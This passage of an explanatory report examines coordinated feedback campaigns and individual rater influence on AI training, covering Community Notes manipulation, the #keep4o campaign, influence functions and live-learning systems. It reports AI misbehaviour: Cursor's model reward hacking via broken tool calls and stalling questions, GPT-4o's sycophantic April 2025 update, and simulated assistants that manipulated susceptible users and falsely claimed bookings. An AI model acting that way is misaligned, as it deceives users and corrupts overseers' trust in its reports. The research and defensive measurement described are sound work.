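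### Signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal of a campaign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Many ratings arrive within hours | An update broke something, or the news sent people to the same question |
| Comments share the same wording | People pasted the same error message or chose from the product's list of reasons |
| Accounts rate only one subject | They use the product for one job, or rate only when something goes wrong |
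| The same people have agreed before | They share a profession, a language or a taste |

Timing is especially easy to misread. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to stop OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o. Posting surged when OpenAI first removed the model, and again when it announced and carried out the final retirement. The posters were organized, but they were also reacting to real events.

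Combining signals helps less than it seems to, because the signals often aren't independent. Suppose one burst of feedback in 20 is a campaign, and each signal is three times as likely in a campaign as in an innocent burst. One signal raises the probability of a campaign from 5% to 14%, and all four would raise it to 81% if they were independent. But if an update breaks a spreadsheet function, accountants will, without coordinating, complain on the same morning, paste the same error message, rate nothing else, and turn out to have agreed in the past.

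Staff should therefore check the complaint before investigating the people who made it. If the deadline is wrong, they should correct it even if a forum organized all the ratings. If the answer is accurate and people object to its tone or politics, the developer needs to find out whether anyone outside the group agrees.

### Scoring approval from different camps

Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for that wider agreement. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford and X, give the core formula for the rating that rater u should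 give note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating across the system, and iᵤ measures how generous this rater is. The rater's leaning is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product is positive when both lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's quality, iₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared leaning explains.

Nobody tells the program who leans which way. It starts from the ratings and finds the values that minimize

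Σ [(actual − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)].

The penalties keep the estimates small when there is little evidence. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on leaning, so the program attributes approval to a shared leaning where it can. The basic conditions for publishing a note are a quality of at least 0.40 and a leaning between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for every rater, and one camp of raters has a leaning of −0.5 while the other has +0.5. Everyone rates the note helpful, which leaves 0.8 of each rating to explain. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the penalty on quality in the live system works like about nine extra ratings of zero quality. With the raters' own values held fixed, this gives the following scores.

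| Raters, all answering "helpful" | Note's leaning | Note's quality | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from the +0.5 camp | 0.81 | 0.32 | No |
| 400 from the +0.5 camp | 0.88 | 0.35 | No |
| 5 from each camp | 0 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 20 from each camp | 0 | 0.65 | Yes |

When the two camps agree, giving the note a leaning would improve the prediction for one camp and worsen it for the other, so the algorithm attributes the approval to quality. When only one camp has rated, it attributes most of the approval to a leaning. More ratings from that camp never raise the quality above 0.36 in this example. A more moderate camp, at +0.3, could raise it above 0.40 through volume alone, but the note's leaning would then be at least 0.6 and the second condition would block it.

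One odd side effect of the fit is that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality score. With the raters' values fixed, the fit amounts to drawing a straight line through the note's ratings, with raters' leanings along the horizontal axis. The note's quality is the height of the line at zero. Suppose raters at −0.5 all like a note. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line tilts and its height at zero can rise. Selvam and colleagues call this arguably undesirable.

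An AI developer can use this method only where many people rate the same things, because the program estimates raters' leanings from their disagreements. It therefore won't work for most ratings of chatbot answers, but it could work for a list of proposed changes to the shared default, which the developer could show to thousands of people. Even then, it suits contested questions better than needs that only one group has. A change that helps screen-reader users and leaves everyone else indifferent might never win approval from both camps.

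### Suppressing notes and faking agreement

A Community Note is published only if it gets broad approval, so a group can block one by withholding approval. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes of one leaning and rated everything else honestly.

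When the group made up about 5% of raters, the system began to suppress more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20%, it published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while untargeted notes were unaffected. The share of raters the group needed to suppress nine-tenths of its targets ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the polarization and rating habits of honest raters.

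X has a filter that removes people whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. In a related simulation, where bad raters marked down all helpful notes without coordinating, the filter worked until the bad raters made up about 12% of all raters. Above that share, their ratings changed the final verdicts and so no longer looked wrong.

The simulations overstate some dangers and understate others. In X's actual data, 5% of raters would be about 58,000 people, but the simulated raters were spread across all the notes. A group that concentrated on a few would probably need far fewer members. A missing note isn't evidence of sabotage, because in the simulations, the algorithm missed 30–40% of helpful notes even with honest, unpolarized raters. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published on one side, which dropped from about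 20% to 1% in their simulation. This requires a reliable way to tell which side a note is on, but the algorithm's estimates become less accurate under attack.

A group can also fake agreement between camps. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen leaning. The resulting leanings ranged from −0.4 to +0.4, so accounts from different camps could all praise the same note. Among recent notes with below-median quality scores, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings. With only the leanings the simulated accounts achieved, the figure was 7.0%. The estimated cost for one note was $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers. Ten friends who agreed to play opposite sides would already have phone numbers and so avoid most of that cost.

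These figures apply to the core formula, but X also has other safeguards. X looks for people who repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, though accounts with faked leanings can supply those. Because of this research, X added a rule that it doesn't show a note that scores much better among all raters than among a sample of contributors it asked for ratings. When X asks only one contributor in 100, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which raises the cost to about $3,000.

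### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal keeps the estimates of raters' leanings but changes the test for publication. It compares the support for a new note with the support earlier published notes had when X approved them. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each side: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong leanings. To qualify, a note must be at least as strong as five earlier published notes on all eight measures, and no rejected note can have been at least as strong as the new one. Total support must also reach a minimum, and the note must still pass after one more strongly opposed rating from either side.

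Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, this rule would have published 105,019, while X published 91,670. The rule would have published 75% of the notes X chose, typically 0.9 hours earlier. Laprevotte evaluated the notes on which the two systems disagreed using ratings from people X had shown notes at random. These raters found the notes that only the rule would have published helpful 85.8% of the time and the notes that only X published helpful 86.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

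If X added this rule to its current system, notes would become harder to block and, as a result, easier to push through. A single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%. A developer who adapted the rule for changes to a chatbot would probably want changes to be easier to block and harder to push through, because a good change that arrives late usually does less harm than a bad one that reaches every user.

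### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users without notice. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and watch how much they used it, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. Willison (2025) reports that by August 12 all paying users had GPT-4o again and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

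On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Gizmochina (2026) reported that a petition had gathered over 22,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI didn't back down. Business, enterprise and education customers could use the model inside their own custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page.

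OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1% represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated about 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users. AIChief, a news site, used weekly users instead and got 800,000. The percentage understates demand because only paying users could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

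The campaign's requests were fairly modest. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, accepted GPT-5 as the default and asked for a switch to let subscribers keep the old model. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) also accused it of breaking its promise of notice. By October 2026, some supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that the company wouldn't have to keep running it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report.

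A small number of accounts wrote many of the campaign's posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the campaign's hashtag from nine days in August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. If OpenAI had given every post equal weight, those ten accounts would have had 28% of the influence, compared with 2.6% if it had counted each account once. The campaign grew over the following months, and Yiwen Wu's collection of 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each.

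A few posters can have many supporters. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post about the loss of GPT-4o that received 10,000 upvotes. The campaign was organized, but many of its members were plainly sincere.

### Whether intensity should have counted

The strength of the reaction was good evidence that losing the model overnight had hurt people. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other things. Among the posts in Yiwen Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping it, 28% argued that nothing equivalent was available. A small group can establish a harm like this, and the remedy these users wanted, continued access for people who chose the model, would not have changed other users' answers.

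Intensity is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have kept the model indefinitely. Running an old model takes money and staff time, so the number of people who use it matters. There were also safety concerns, which users' devotion to the model couldn't resolve. The Decoder, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that a support group had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. That doesn't prove GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, since it was the default for so long that it would probably appear in most cases anyway.

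The model may also have partly caused this devotion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A developer that chose which models to keep by how intensely users objected would favour the models that make people most attached. This is a reason to ask people what they are losing instead of measuring how upset they are. Some losses, such as a disrupted creative project, don't depend on attachment.

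The campaign's feedback also affected people who had never asked for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality, and most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2 by January. OpenAI responded partly by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which affect only the people who use them. To set the shared default, it needed to know whether other users wanted a warmer model too. They may well have, but in its announcement OpenAI cites only feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users".

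On this evidence, the campaigners' intensity justified the reversal in August and more than 15 days' notice in 2026, but it didn't entitle them to a larger say in how ChatGPT talks to everyone else.

### Responses short of deletion

Deleting the 600 ratings of the tax answers will bring the negative share back to 12%, but if the 600 people were right, the developer will also lose their warning about those answers. A less drastic response does less harm if the developer has misjudged the ratings.

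One option is to wait before acting on ratings. X holds a newly approved note for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it, which gives other people time to rate it. A chatbot developer can keep a sudden burst of ratings out of training for a week or two, since matters of taste are rarely urgent. Without a delay, a system that updates as often as Cursor's could learn from a campaign before anyone has looked at the ratings. Staff should still check factual complaints on the first day, so that an error such as a wrong deadline doesn't remain while the ratings are on hold.

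The delay also leaves time for a survey of randomly chosen users, which a campaign can't easily influence because its members can't volunteer. If 5,000 of a million users belong to a campaign, a random sample of 400 will include about two of them. But campaigners may be more willing to answer. If all of them reply and only 10% of other users do, they will supply about 19 of every 400 answers, which is still too few to decide most questions.

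A survey of all users can miss a serious problem that affects only a few. A sample of 400 would probably have included no daily users of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have learned from it whether most people wanted a warmer default, but not what the remaining GPT-4o users would lose. To learn that, OpenAI would have needed a second random sample, drawn from people who still used the model, which would also have reached those who never posted about it.

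The developer can then report the campaign's ratings separately instead of averaging them with the rest. The report to staff on the tax answers might look like this.

| Source | People | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Usual raters | 200 | 12% |
| Tuesday's burst | 600 | 95% |
| Random sample of people who asked about the form | 400 | 14% |

The sample's margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so these figures suggest the burst doesn't reflect what most people who use the answers think. If staff have also confirmed the answers are accurate, the default can stay. If the sample had come back at 60%, the burst would have been an early sign of real agreement, and the developer could still have learned from the 600 ratings and their comments.

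## Testing one person's influence before and after release

Caps, medians and identity checks limit what one person can put into training. That person's effect on the finished model may still be much larger or smaller than their weight suggests, so a developer should measure it before each release:

1. Count each person's ratings, overall and by subject, and calculate the share that comes from the top 1% of raters.
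2. Retrain the model without each of the heaviest raters in turn, or estimate what would happen.
3. Compare the versions on the subjects that person rates most, and in general.
4. Hold the release if anyone's effect exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

In the running example, the top 1% are the heavy rater and nine others. These ten people supply 50.5% of the ratings, but a cap of 10 ratings per person reduces their share of the weight to 1.4%. Counting ratings by subject also identifies people who don't stand out in the overall count, such as someone who has given only 40 ratings but is the only person to rate answers about beekeeping.

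### Retraining without one person

Let b be something measurable about the model, such as the percentage of its answers that are short. Person v's influence on b is

Iᵥ = b(model trained on everyone) − b(model trained without v).

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies this definition to simulated robots that learn from several users' corrections. The users were computer programs, so the researchers could rerun a robot's whole history without one user and see what the others would have done.

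Training involves random choices, such as which examples go into each batch, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly. In the robot experiments, a user's presence changed the robot's actions only 1.0 to 1.75 times as much as a new set of random choices did. Comparing one run with a person to one without may therefore reveal little. Suppose the percentage of short answers varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single pair of runs would measure a person's influence with a margin of error of 5.5 points, and eight runs with the person and eight without would reduce that to 2. Testing the ten most active raters would then take 88 runs, eight with everyone and eight without each person. That might be practical for a reward model, but probably not for a large language model.

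Retraining is better at finding one serious outlier than at ranking all users. When one of three users was clearly harmful, Pathak and Krishna identified that user as the most influential in 85–95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, the estimated ranking had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with the true one. Counting the corrections that pushed the robot in a given direction ranked users about as well, although retraining was better at identifying the most influential user. Random variation in the true ranking may explain part of the weak correlation.

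Retraining also misses the removed person's indirect effect on other people's ratings. Those people rated a model that the removed person had already influenced, and they might have rated a different model differently. In the robot experiments, this mattered little when users took over the controls completely. In that case, retraining on the remaining sessions in their original order came as close to the correct robot as random variation allowed. When users only nudged the robot 30% of the way toward what they wanted, each correction was mostly the robot's own action, and no method fully removed the earlier user's influence.

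Most of the text in an accepted edit usually comes from the model. If one programmer's ratings teach an assistant to write terse comments and other people then correct a word here and there, those people's edits keep the terse comments in the data after the programmer's ratings are removed. The measured influence is therefore probably too low for this kind of feedback.

Removing people one at a time can also hide an effect that two people share. Suppose two heavy raters each give 500 ratings in favour of short answers about cooking, and everyone else combined gives 400 against. Short answers still have a majority if either heavy rater is removed, but not if both are. The developer should also try removing groups of accounts that rate alike.

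### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of a rating from a model that the developer has already trained. The idea is to increase the weight of one rating by a tiny amount and calculate how fast some result would change. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. Their result is the loss L on a validation set, a separate collection of comparisons that the developer trusts:

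influence(x) = −(slope of L)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on rating x).

Each slope is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how much the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training loss. If the influence is positive, giving the rating more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted comparisons.

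Removing a rating lowers its weight by 1/N, where N is the number of ratings. To estimate the effect of removing a person, the developer can add up the influence of all their ratings:

change in L ≈ −(1/N) × Σ influence(x), over all of that person's ratings x.

This straight-line approximation is least accurate for the people with the most influence. Suppose the model's percentage of short answers equals the percentage of ratings that favour them. In the running example, the approximation predicts that removing the heavy rater would lower the figure from 50% to 25%, but it would actually fall to zero. For someone who supplies 1% of the ratings, the approximation underestimates the effect of removing them by only 1%. A developer can therefore use influence functions to screen thousands of people, then retrain without the ratings of the few who stand out or who supply a large share of the data.

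The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress the slopes for each rating from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 ratings, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for an earlier method. The developer can reuse the compressed slopes, so testing a second behaviour takes little extra time.

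The researchers tested whether the method finds biased labels by changing some of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons. In one experiment, 6.56% of the labels wrongly favoured longer answers, and in another, 4.17% favoured flattering ones. A biased label got a higher influence score than an unbiased one about 80% of the time for length and about 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then looked for length bias in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct, so a developer who deleted every flagged label would lose many good ones.

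These tests scored individual ratings, not people. The robot study did estimate the influence of whole users, using a simpler calculation that leaves out the Hessian. Its estimated ranking of users correlated only weakly with the true ranking (0.11 to 0.18), and the estimate for the harmful user changed sign depending on how users made their corrections. Estimates like these need to be checked by retraining.

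Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated which votes mattered most in historical data from Chatbot Arena, removed them and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the originally second-ranked model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The whole procedure takes under three minutes on a laptop for a leaderboard with about 50,000 votes.

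Rankings reverse most easily where scores are close, so this result doesn't mean that two votes could greatly change a model trained on the same data. The developer should measure how much a behaviour changes, as well as whether one option overtakes another.

### Choosing what to test

An average score across many subjects can hide a complete reversal on one of them. If a test has 10,000 questions and ten concern the subject that one person rates, getting all ten wrong lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The altered models in *LLM Hypnosis* likewise kept their general knowledge scores. The developer therefore needs questions about the favoured subjects of each of the heaviest raters, as well as a general test to catch effects beyond those subjects.

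These extra tests can be small. Min and colleagues could detect biased ratings with as few as 50 well-chosen validation examples. When they took the examples from a different dataset, biased ratings outscored unbiased ones 62% of the time, down from 80%.

A test of a person's influence on a model shouldn't use labels from that person. In the running example, if the developer sets aside a random 10% of the ratings for testing, about half will come from the heavy rater, and a model that follows that rater's taste will score well. The developer can avoid this by putting all of each person's ratings in either the training set or the test set, and by weighting people equally in the test.

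Collecting several labels per item also helps. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in an experiment with user traffic. One of their reward models predicted 59% of the labels when they picked one annotator's label at random for each pair, but 71% on pairs where the annotators agreed. Trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones when judged by the randomly picked labels.

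### Setting a tolerance

The limit on one person's influence should apply to how much they change the model's behaviour, not to their share of the data, because a small share can sometimes have a large effect.

The table shows the heavy rater's influence on the percentage of short answers, in percentage points. These figures hold if the heavy rater always wants short answers and nobody else does, all of the heavy rater's counted ratings concern the subject, and the model's answers match the weighted ratings.

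| Subject | Pooled training | Cap of 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Draws all of the others' ratings | 50 | 0.5 |
| Draws 10% of the others' ratings | 91 | 4.8 |
| Draws two of the others' ratings | 99.9 | 83 |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the cap passes on general behaviour but fails on both narrower subjects. The developer would hold the release and could, for example, keep the old behaviour on a subject until enough people have rated it. A measured influence of 1 point with a margin of error of 2 would also fail, because the true figure could be as high as 3.

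The right tolerance depends on the behaviour. A shift of two points may be reasonable for answer length, but no single user should measurably loosen a safety limit. Confirmed factual corrections need to be exempt from these limits.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Cursor's release cycle can be as short as five hours, which leaves no time for 88 training runs. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, in live comparisons, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

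They also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which the model gained reward without doing better work. The model uses tools, such as commands that read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. Cursor then counted those examples as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

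Neither problem depended on a particular user, so removing people one at a time wouldn't have revealed either. But Jackson and colleagues don't mention a weight or cap per user. A company that updates this often could apply a cap to every update and run the removal test weekly on the accumulated data. The test will matter more if Cursor builds versions for individual organizations, an idea it is exploring, because the average person in a team of 20 programmers would supply 5% of the feedback.

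There is some evidence that waiting a week does little harm. *DMA* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that ran for several months on the AI assistant of a large telecommunications and cloud company. The assistant looks up documents before it answers, and users' feedback changed how it ranked those documents, while the language model stayed the same. Users seemed satisfied or neutral in 77.37% of sessions with the learned ranking, compared with 62.11% with a fixed ranking. Another AI model judged this from the transcripts. It agreed closely with human judges, but apparent satisfaction doesn't prove that the answers were correct.

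The system updated its ranking after about 500 new pieces of feedback. Bai and colleagues weight some feedback by its reliability but describe no limit per person, so someone who gave 100 pieces in a short time could supply a fifth of the feedback used in an update. With weekly updates, satisfaction was 76.21%, compared with 77.54% for the more frequent updates. Weekly updates kept over 90% of the improvement on the fixed ranking, though the loss was greater in weeks when the company released new products.

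Heavy raters can distort the live test as well as the training. Suppose a developer gives one model to half of the 1,000 people in the running example and another model to the other half, then compares the percentage of thumbs-up ratings. The heavy rater would supply 67% of the ratings in their group. If the developer averages each person's ratings first, the heavy rater counts for 0.2% of the group's result. The telecommunications trial had a related problem, and its margins of error allow for links between sessions from the same person.

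None of Cursor's post, OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, and the report on the trial gives a limit on one person's influence. YouTube's engineers did disclose that they trained their video recommendation system on the same number of examples from every user. A chatbot developer could publish the most influence it allows one person to have and the largest influence it has measured, without revealing anyone's ratings.

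### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the best-known failure of training on user feedback, would probably have passed a test of one person's influence. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests. Four employees said that users in the live trial preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times.

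Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, management chose the trial results over the testers' doubts. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

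The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A cap on each person's ratings wouldn't have fixed this, because many users shared the preference for agreeable answers. Suppose 1,000 people have equal weight and 55% of them prefer the more flattering of two answers. If the original model gives each answer half the time, the best possible model under the drift penalty, at τ = 0.1, gives the flattering one 88% of the time. Removing any one person changes that figure by about 0.2 percentage points, so every person passes the test even though the model usually gives the flattering answer.

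To catch a bias that many users share, the developer can remove all user ratings instead of just one person's. It would train one version with the ratings and one without, then compare them on a sycophancy test. It should also test all the changes together, since those in the April update had looked good separately. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when live trials look good. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

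Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from research datasets, not from user ratings in a live product, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. Even so, a developer who finds sycophancy in a finished model should check the earlier stages of training before blaming its raters.

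### Models that learn to treat some users differently

A small group of users can also change how a model treats people like them without changing how it treats everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to manipulative or deceptive answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). Even when only 2% of users rated such answers well, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity changed little, and in one setting the sycophancy score fell as the harmful behaviour increased.

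Giving every user equal weight doesn't prevent this. The susceptible users have only 2% of the overall influence, but if the model can recognize them, they have nearly all the influence over how it treats them. As a group, they are like a person who rates a subject that nobody else rates. But removing any one of them would change little, because the others would still teach the model the same behaviour.

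A random sample of conversations isn't much help either. Among 500 conversations, about ten would involve a susceptible user, and if the model manipulated half of those users, only five conversations (1%) would be harmful. The developer will learn far more from 500 test conversations in which the user seems lonely or gullible, or has a stored profile suggesting that they are.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other AI models to filter out harmful examples. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others. One simulated booking assistant, trained without a filter, learned to claim that it had made bookings when it hadn't. Training with a filter stopped these lies, but the assistant instead tried to persuade users that they hadn't wanted to book. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results don't show how many real people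 would reward such behaviour.

Feedback can also mislead a model when users are just being polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of up to a year, training small models each night on the day's attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In customer-service tasks where customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, 80% of the training examples were failures that customers had thanked the model for. In shopping tasks, one version treated polite thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to perform worse at the end (a correlation of −0.81).

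Each of these models learned from a single user, so no other ratings could offset the mistakes. Kongsilp tracked the decline with a fixed set of test tasks that were kept out of training. The developer of a personal model could run a test like this after each update and restore the last good version if the score drops, even if the user gave only thumbs-up ratings.
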